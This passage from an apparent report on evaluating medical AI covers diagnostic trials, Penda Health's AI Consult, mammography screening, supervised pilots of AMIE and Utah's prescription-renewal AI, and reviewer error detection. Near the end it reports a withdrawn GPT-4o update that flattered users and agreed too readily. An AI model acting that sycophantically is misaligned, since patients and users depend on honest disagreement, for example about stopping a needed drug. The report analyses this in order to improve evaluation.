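The models already scored 95% for naming conditions, and more medical knowledge could hardly have raised that, so a newer model would have to help people mainly by conversing better. It might ask where the pain is instead of waiting for the user to mention it. AMIE asked such questions of the actors playing its patients, but they had learned scripts, and only a trial with untrained users can show how much the questions help.

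### A system's performance and a team's

Participants in Bean's trial did much worse than the models they were using did on their own. In other trials, people using a system did about as well as the system alone, or better than people without it. Researchers can tell these situations apart only if they also test the system by itself.

RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on ALLIANCE, a randomised trial with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. The physicians first diagnosed three patients from published case reports unaided. They then diagnosed them again, half with access to Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based system that European regulators have cleared for medical use, and half with their usual resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the unaided scores.

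| | Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, unaided | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, with help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among top three, with help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Both groups improved by about the same amount, and the ten-point difference in the third row could easily be due to chance. The clear benefit was speed. Without a comparison group, the researchers would have seen accuracy rise by half after doctors consulted the system and might have credited the system with the improvement.

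Prof. Valmed alone also got 33.3% of first diagnoses right. Its users therefore had little to gain from following it more closely, so the developer needs to improve the system itself. In Bean's trial, by contrast, the models were already good at identifying the likely conditions, but this information was not reaching the users.

The doctors' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% after they used Prof. Valmed, a larger increase than in their accuracy. A clinic might still value saving two minutes per case, as long as its doctors don't skip confirming tests because they feel more confident. But the trial had only three cases, all of rare or unusual diseases, so it provides little evidence about speed or accuracy with the patients rheumatologists see every day.

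*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found a very large benefit in the same specialty. Among its 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, while nobody in the control group did. This doesn't contradict the other trial, whose participants had more knowledge to begin with and worked on different cases. A hospital can't assume that either result applies to its own staff.

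### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

The most informative trial of a language model in ordinary care took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks their work through the electronic record. Whenever an officer completes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice the officer can open or ignore. Red warns of a serious problem, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

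Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. Officers had to click a button to consult the first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. When the team tried checking the notes just before a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the officer had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models, because advice is of little use after the officer has decided.

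*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When GPT-4.1 did the grading instead, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so a study that relied on the model grader would have reported a larger benefit. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

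The tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, or 7 per 100. Since this was a 13% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet when Penda telephoned patients afterwards, only 4.3% of those treated without it said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the errors therefore made no difference that patients had noticed by then. Some may have been harmless, and others may have been gaps in the notes rather than in the care. If an officer asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer, for example, a tool that prompts for fuller notes can correct the error without changing what happens to the patient.

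*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, followed patients more closely than the previous study. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients, because an officer who learns something from the tool in one consultation can't forget it in the next. Trials that randomise groups, here the patients of each officer, are called cluster-randomised. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients after three days and after 14.

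The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians reviewed each possible failure without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
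| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio here is the odds of failure with the tool divided by the odds without it. For an outcome this rare, 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures with the tool. Because the interval includes 1, the result is also compatible with no effect.

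### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw figures show slightly more failures with the tool, and the adjusted figure shows fewer. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%. If clinics like Zimmerman have sicker patients, the AI group will have more failures for reasons unrelated to the tool.

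Suppose there are only two clinics, and the tool prevents a quarter of failures at both. At the first, which has sicker patients, failures fall from 4% to 3%. At the second, they fall from 1% to 0.75%. If 70% of the AI group and 30% of the control group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rate is 2.3% with the tool and 1.9% without it, so the tool looks harmful even though it helps at both clinics.

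The adjusted analysis avoids this by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also allows for differences between officers, so a few busy officers with many failures don't dominate the result. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation, although each estimate was very imprecise. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it doesn't establish that the tool prevented any failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the effect was between 13 fewer failures and one extra failure per 1,000 patients.

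### Better notes and ignored warnings

Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the AI group's notes higher. The odds of a higher rating were 74% greater for the diagnosis and 71% greater for the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear change in several decisions, including whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment and whether officers started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the higher ratings may partly reflect GPT-4o's writing.

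Another set of reviews covered 1,000 red warnings. The panel judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 28% of cases. A panel reading notes may not know an officer's reasons for not fully following the advice, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test. Even so, the trial measured the benefit patients got from the tool, which was less than its advice could have given them.

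A 14-day follow-up may also miss some of the tool's benefits. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, Njeri would have sent the boy home, and nothing might have gone visibly wrong within 14 days, though one case can't show how often this happens.

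Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms, but a serious harm that affects about 1 in 1,600 patients could still fail to appear among 4,693 patients. The tool cost four US cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

### How many patients a trial needs

Finding a small difference between two groups takes many more patients than estimating one group's failure rate. If the failure rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

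n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, known as its power. For a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0148 = 0.0344. Dividing by 0.005² and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 10,800 patients per group.

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which requires a sample of only about 2,300 per group before other allowances. Few interventions in primary care halve the failure rate, and this tool was unlikely to do so because its users fully followed only a fifth of its serious warnings. The trial's confidence interval also makes a reduction that large implausible.

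Clustering raises the numbers further. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a new officer would. The sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how alike the results are among patients of the same officer. The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. On the same assumptions, detecting the fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take 16,200 patients in each group and about 360 officers in total.

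Penda could not have made up the difference by running the trial for longer with the same staff. However many patients 103 officers see, they cannot provide more information than about 9,200 independent patients per group would, and the trial required 10,800. The same limit applies when a tester reruns a system on the same cases. A larger trial would need other clinic networks.

Rarer outcomes need even larger trials. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Another, Alastair Denniston, said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may barely change their outcomes. For such patients, researchers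 may learn more by measuring a few decisions that earlier trials have linked to outcomes, such as treating high blood pressure.

### Mammography

Breast cancer screening is much easier to study this way. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening supported by AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

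The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
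| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between screening rounds) with AI support and 93 with standard screening. It also reports that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. A higher detection rate isn't enough to show a benefit, since screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better check because finding harmless tumours doesn't reduce their number.

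MASAI had 11 times as many patients as the Penda trial, but its main result is about as imprecise, because precision depends mostly on the number of events. MASAI had 175 interval cancers, and Penda had 196 treatment failures. The ratio of interval cancer rates in MASAI was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

MASAI succeeded partly because it set an easier target. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening. The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% higher, so the AI passed narrowly, but this does not prove that it prevents interval cancers. Similar results are still enough to make the AI worth using because it greatly reduces radiologists' work. The Penda tool saved no consultation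 time, so the case for using it depends more on better care. Its confidence interval would also have met a 20% margin, but this is weak evidence because that margin would have been chosen after the results were known.

The screening question also suits a trial. Every woman has the same examination, and a later cancer diagnosis is a clear outcome that doctors would record anyway. An AI system that gives general advice in primary care has no single outcome like this. Because the screening software reads images after the appointment, researchers could randomise individual women, which avoids the clustering that made the Penda trial less efficient.

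### Whether trials are too slow

Developers replace language models within months, so a trial may report on a system that nobody uses any more. MASAI enrolled its first patient in 2021, and its final results appeared in 2026. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by the time the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what the technology can do.

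Much of the delay comes after a trial ends. Penda's trial enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in under three months. The researchers submitted the paper five months after enrolment ended, and the journal took almost six more months to accept it. Releasing the main results as soon as they are ready would make them much more useful. MASAI could not have saved as much time this way, because it had to wait two years to count later cancers.

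Platform trials can test several versions of a tool without starting again each time. They keep one protocol and one network of hospitals running, add new treatments as they appear, and drop those that fail. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments started in March 2020 and had shown by June that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. A clinic network could similarly give each new version of a tool to a random share of its clinicians. It would need to compare them with clinicians working without the tool during the same months, since the mix of illnesses changes over the year. Each version would also need enough patients. Penda's trial enrolled about 110 a day, and at that rate enrolling 32,400 would take more than nine months. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so a trial that relied on routine records and follow-up calls could be much faster, though the data would be of somewhat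 lower quality.

Once a tool has proved helpful, clinicians may refuse to work without it, and researchers will have to compare the new version with the old one. The difference between two versions is usually smaller than the difference between a tool and nothing, so these trials need even more patients.

Another reply is to test a kind of use rather than a particular model. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda could swap in a different model, and a trial of it partly tests the practice of checking notes in the background and interrupting only for serious problems. Some of its lessons should still apply after GPT-4o is replaced. The panel already approved of 92% of the red warnings, so a better model could raise that figure by at most eight percentage points. There was far more room for improvement in how officers responded, which depends on training and the design of the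 warnings as well as on the model. But a new model might also catch problems that GPT-4o missed or introduce new faults, so its developer can't assume the result still holds.

A trial of an old model is stronger evidence about a new one if it found a benefit than if it found none. If a tool helped patients in a trial, a new version will probably help too, provided that it does at least as well on the clinic's past cases and in silent running, and that clinicians see and use it in the same way. If the trial found no benefit, a better model might still succeed where the old one failed. Bean's result should therefore not stop anyone from testing a newer chatbot with the public, but a developer who claims that it helps people make better decisions still needs a trial with people to show it.

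## Supervised practice with real patients

Some developers start using an AI system with patients without waiting for a randomised trial. Like a new resident, the system works under supervision that loosens as the evidence builds up. A supervisor can protect patients from the system's mistakes while recording how it performs with people who are actually ill, but the record includes only the mistakes that the supervisor notices.

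### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE, the Google system that outscored doctors in text consultations with actors, has since taken histories from real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes its use between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice in Boston. Patients who had booked an urgent visit chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the complaint, summarised the patient's answers so that the patient could correct any mistakes, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

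A physician watched every chat through a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- The patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation with the AI was causing the patient serious distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call and corrected anything AMIE had got wrong. The patient then saw a different clinician, who received the transcript and a summary. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment and read all the transcripts to check that the supervision was working.

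Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's records, including later test results and specialists' notes, and agreed on a final diagnosis. The analysis covers 98 of the 100 patients who finished a chat. The other two never had their appointment, one because she was out of state and one because the symptoms had gone.

| Final diagnosis | Patients | Share |
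|---|---|---|
| First on AMIE's list | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| Among the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| Anywhere on the list (up to seven) | 88 of 98 | 90% |

No supervisor stopped a chat, but the preprint mentions three occasions when one spoke up: to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, Google's blog). According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement.

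Six out of 98 is about 6%, and with so few patients the true rate could be as high as 12%. Some of these interventions were probably minor, but they measure AMIE's performance better than the number of stops does. A supervisor who will speak to the patient in ten minutes has little reason to interrupt over a wrong date, or even a missing warning that can wait until then.

### AMIE's plans and the clinicians' plans

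AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw. Physicians compared these plans and AMIE's lists of diagnoses with the clinicians' own. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, and most also had AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. AMIE tended to list more possible diagnoses, which is sensible when it can't examine the patient, but a longer list leads to more tests. The study therefore can't show whether AMIE's plans cost more because it judged costs poorly or because it lacked information. A fairer test would be to give AMIE the record and the examination findings and see whether its plans became cheaper.

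The researchers put the plans into a common format and cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the same length to hide from the physicians which were AMIE's. This only partly worked. The physicians made a guess about the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

A more serious problem with the 90% figure is that AMIE's list could have led clinicians to record the diagnoses that the internists later used to judge whether AMIE was correct. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested on a clinician's judgment. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list before they saw the patient. Of the 60 surveys returned, 44 came from clinicians who had read the transcript or summary, and in 57% of these the clinician thought it had probably or definitely changed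 what they did.

AMIE was somewhat more accurate on the untested diagnoses, as this explanation would predict. But the difference was not significant, and mild illnesses that don't need a test may be easier to diagnose. Its accuracy was still high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, and these cases are the better evidence.

### Who took part, and what 100 chats can show

The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and the researchers excluded many kinds of patient:

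- anyone whom clinic staff had judged to need emergency care
- pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints
- anyone under 18, new to the practice, or with a main language other than English in their records
- people with more than one main complaint
- people who didn't use the clinic's online portal or had only a phone to chat on

Most of these exclusions made the study safer or easier to run, but they also removed patients a chatbot is most likely to fail with. AMIE never had to send anyone to an emergency department, so the study doesn't show whether it would. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but at least half of the participants were under 50. Supervisors noticed that older patients often took longer because they typed slowly or had many drugs and illnesses to describe.

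Screening patients in advance can miss complaints that an AI system isn't meant to handle. Two people who started a chat turned out to want help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, although the clinic had recorded another reason for the visit. The system has to recognise such complaints when they come up, and a test that excludes patients who have them can't show whether it does.

A hundred chats are enough to reveal common problems, but even if none of them is stopped, the rule of three implies that the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. That limit also assumes that every chat used the same system, and the researchers moved AMIE to a smaller, faster model after 50 chats because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but each version was tested with only about 50 patients, and 50 chats without a stop can't rule out a rate of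 6%.

Supervision may also have changed how patients behaved. They knew a doctor was watching, which probably discouraged them from arguing with AMIE or challenging it with things they had read online. Real patients still rated the conversations lower than healthy actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy. That difference is a reason to be careful with the actors' ratings.

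AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses is a poor way to choose which chats supervisors should watch, although watching only the low-confidence chats would save physicians a lot of time. The researchers found that its confidence rose during a chat by about as much when the final list of diagnoses was wrong as when it was right.

### Utah's staged pilots

The Boston supervisors watched every patient from start to finish. Utah is testing a less intensive arrangement, in which supervision loosens after a set number of patients. In the pilot, an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country that lets an AI system legally take part in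 renewal decisions. The system can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

In October 2026 Utah began a second pilot, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the pilot's stages.

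| Supervision | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physicians check a sample | After that | After that, weekly |

These stages resemble the levels of entrustment for residents, except that the plan sets numerical thresholds in advance, whereas a supervisor decides when a resident is ready. Nolla's thresholds are lower than Doctronic's, even though starting a drug takes more judgment than renewing one. The likely justification is that less can go wrong, since Nolla's system chooses from a short list of topical treatments. If physicians found no errors at all in the first stage, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.2% for Doctronic and 3% for Nolla. A 3% rate of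 unsuitable prescriptions is tolerable for acne creams but would not be for blood thinners.

The strength of the evidence from Doctronic's 250 patients depends on whether the count covers all drugs together or restarts for each class of drug. The state's public memorandum on the pilot doesn't specify which. With about 190 drugs on the list, a combined count would average little more than one patient per drug, and many drugs might not appear at all because a few common ones would make up most of the requests. A separate count for each class would give the 1.2% limit for blood thinners and for statins individually. That would be a much stronger test because a prescriber should ask different questions about the two, such as asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding.

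### First results

In the first results from Doctronic's pilot, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to a physician, and the physicians thought 69% of those escalations were right. These rates give the following counts per 1,000 requests:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
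| System escalated | 193 | 87 |

The 87 unnecessary escalations took up physicians' time but did patients little harm. The 65 disputed renewals matter more, because they would have gone to the pharmacy if nobody had been checking. The physicians objected to automatic renewal in 258 cases (65 + 193), and the system escalated 193 of these, or about three-quarters.

A physician may dispute a renewal because the drug is dangerous for the patient, or only because they would have preferred to ask one more question. If every dispute counted as an error, the system would be far from ready to work alone. The sequential test that treats a 2% failure rate as acceptable and 5% as unacceptable would reject a system with a 9% rate after about 55 renewals on average. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that none of the disagreements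 rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic used a published scale, but it supplied the analyses behind these ratings and has an interest in low ratings, so an independent physician should rate at least a sample of the same cases.

After about three months, the pilot was still in its first stage, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, which the state thought were unlikely to harm typical users. The state said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because benefit is mostly measured in later stages.

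### Objections and the state's reply

Doctronic's system relies on a pharmacy database that lists the drugs a patient has collected but doesn't include blood test results or notes from a recent hospital stay. If a hospital doctor has told a patient whose kidneys have deteriorated to stop a drug, the prescription may still look active, and the system can't detect the change unless the patient mentions it. Critics of the pilot therefore want the system to read the patient's health record before it renews any prescription. Members of Utah's boards of medicine and pharmacy also objected to particular drugs on the pilot's list, including flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, and several blood thinners.

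In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) rejected a strict requirement for health records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and that Doctronic note the reason if they decline. One of its arguments is that much ordinary prescribing also happens without a full record. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and doctors covering for a colleague approve refills from a queue with little review. Most states let pharmacists give an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber. A strict rule would also exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate and may have the most to gain.

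The memorandum concedes that these comparisons have limits. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them, and an emergency department can measure blood pressure. Recent test results matter most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is the use Doctronic has chosen.

The state's strongest argument is that its list of drugs already leaves out those for which a health record would matter most, such as drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, the state proposes removing flecainide and similar drugs and adding safeguards for several others. Before each refill of a blood thinner, the system would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and send the patient to a physician after any "yes". The patient would also need current laboratory results on file. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that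 can disturb the body's salts, the state wants a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. If these safeguards are necessary, the original list did include drugs whose safe use depends on recent test results. The critics were right about those drugs, even if a record adds little for many of the rest.

The memorandum also objects to Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state wants Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and drop the cap for renewals in the pilot. This would be fairer to patients and give the company a stronger reason to look for its own errors.

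The dispute over records affects how to interpret the 91% agreement. If the reviewing physicians see only the pharmacy data and the patient's answers, they will approve the system's mistakes whenever the missing fact is in a hospital's files. Adding more physicians who see the same information would not reveal these mistakes.

### Supervisors as a measuring instrument

The error rate recorded in supervised practice depends on both how often the system is wrong and how often the supervisor notices. If a system makes mistakes in 4% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of them, the recorded error rate will be 2.4%. It would be the same for a system that makes mistakes in 2.4% of cases and whose reviewers catch every one.

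Reviewers can also reject correct decisions. If a system makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, and reviewers catch 24 of them but wrongly overrule 3% of the correct decisions (about 29), the override rate is 5.3%. That is above the true error rate of 4%, even though reviewers missed 16 errors. The override rate alone therefore can't show whether the true error rate is higher or lower.

Reviewers tend to defer to an AI's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Chanda's dermatologists made the same kind of mistake when they gave up correct answers for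 a wrong one from CORA that a citation seemed to support.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms as a single set, knowing only, as they read, that half were likely to be abnormal, they missed 12%.

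Finding a tumour in an image is different from finding a mistake in a prescription, so these percentages don't apply to prescriptions. But if prescription reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, a system's record will improve faster than the system does. Suppose the 4% error rate falls to 2%, and reviewers then catch 40% of errors instead of 60%. The recorded rate falls by two-thirds, from 2.4% to 0.8%, although the actual rate has only halved. Staged pilots loosen supervision based on this kind of record.

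High agreement between clinicians and an AI may reflect deference as well as accuracy. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time and its top suggestion 60.9% of the time. Because the clinicians had access to the AI's output when they chose, the review treats these rates as measures of agreement rather than accuracy.

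### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant errors among the cases they review. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to scans of real bags. In a pilot like Doctronic's, the software could occasionally show a reviewer an invented request that the system appears to have wrongly approved, such as a blood thinner for a patient who reports black stools. Once the reviewer had decided, the software would withdraw the request so that it never reached a pharmacy.

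If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 60%, and a recorded error rate of 2.4% becomes an estimated true rate of 4%. With only 50 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 45% and 74%, which puts the true error rate between about 3.2% and 5.3%. Allowing for chance in the 2.4% itself would widen that range.

Planted errors have to be rare, or reviewers will become more alert than usual. If one case in 50 contains a planted error, a test with 50 planted errors needs 2,500 cases, twice as many as the first two stages of Doctronic's pilot contain. Planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers would easily catch an easily invented error like a tenfold overdose, so a test made of such errors would overstate how well they catch real ones. Testers can instead copy mistakes the system has made, though these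 are mostly ones that somebody noticed, so they may be easier to spot than the rest.

To test whether supervisors react when AMIE misleads a patient, testers could schedule a few actors among the real patients, without telling the supervisors which ones are actors, and instruct the chatbot to miss a warning sign in those chats. It would be unethical to do this with real patients.

### Deciding blind

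For a random sample of cases, a second physician could decide from the same information without seeing the system's or the first reviewer's decision, and so couldn't defer to either. A third physician would then settle any disagreements without being told which decision came from whom. This takes two or three times as much physician time per case, so it suits a sample better than a whole pilot. Blind decisions on 250 of Doctronic's first 1,250 patients would show whether the 91% agreement persists when physicians can't see the recommendation.

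Two physicians should decide some of these cases blind, because physicians disagree with each other too. A system that agrees with physicians on 91% of renewals is doing about as well as this kind of test can show if the physicians agree with each other on 92%, but poorly if they agree on 99%.

Two independent reviewers can also be used to estimate the errors that neither of them found. Suppose both check the same 1,000 decisions. The first finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's errors (12 of 24). If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the total must be about 40:

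24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Together they found 32 different errors, so about eight remain. Ecologists use this method to count fish, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. It assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the reviewers will tend to find the same easy ones, and the estimate will be too low. Neither reviewer can find an error if the information they were both given lacks the fact needed to detect it.

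### Following up patients

Later events can expose mistakes that every reviewer missed. For example, the Boston patients' test results could reveal errors in AMIE's diagnoses. For renewed prescriptions, testers could look for later hospital admissions, abnormal blood tests, and cases where another doctor soon stopped the drug.

Patients can come to harm even after a good decision, so these counts need a comparison group. Suppose 2% of patients on a blood thinner have a serious bleed during follow-up when a clinic renews the prescription, and testers want to know whether the rate rises to 3% when an AI renews it. They would need about 3,800 patients in each group, by the usual formula for comparing two groups. That is three times as many patients per group as Doctronic's first two stages cover for one type of drug. Smaller pilots can still use follow-up to find individual mistakes. If a patient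 bleeds two weeks after a renewal, someone can reread the request and check whether the system should have sent it to a physician.

In the first stage of a pilot, outcomes reflect the physician's decisions as well as the AI's, because the physician blocks the AI's worst ones. Testers should therefore record what the AI proposed before anyone changed it. Once the AI acts alone, outcomes reflect only its own decisions, but fewer people are checking them. If one renewal in 500 is dangerous, a physician who checks 20 a week and notices 60% of the dangerous ones will find one about every 42 weeks.

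## Re-testing after release, and proposals to license AI systems

When a hospital approves an AI system after a good trial or a long supervised pilot, it has evidence about one version of the system, used with the patients it had at the time. That evidence becomes less relevant when the system or the patients change. Drift, a change in a system's performance over time, has three main causes: patients or their records change, the developer updates the product, or the supplier of the underlying model changes it.

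### How results go out of date

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) counted the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model as the first cases arrived. The software had not changed, but daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been right, but the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

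A developer's own update can also make a product worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in tests before release, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests used to approve the update measured flattery. Excessive agreement matters in medicine because a patient who wants to stop taking a necessary drug needs a chatbot that will disagree.

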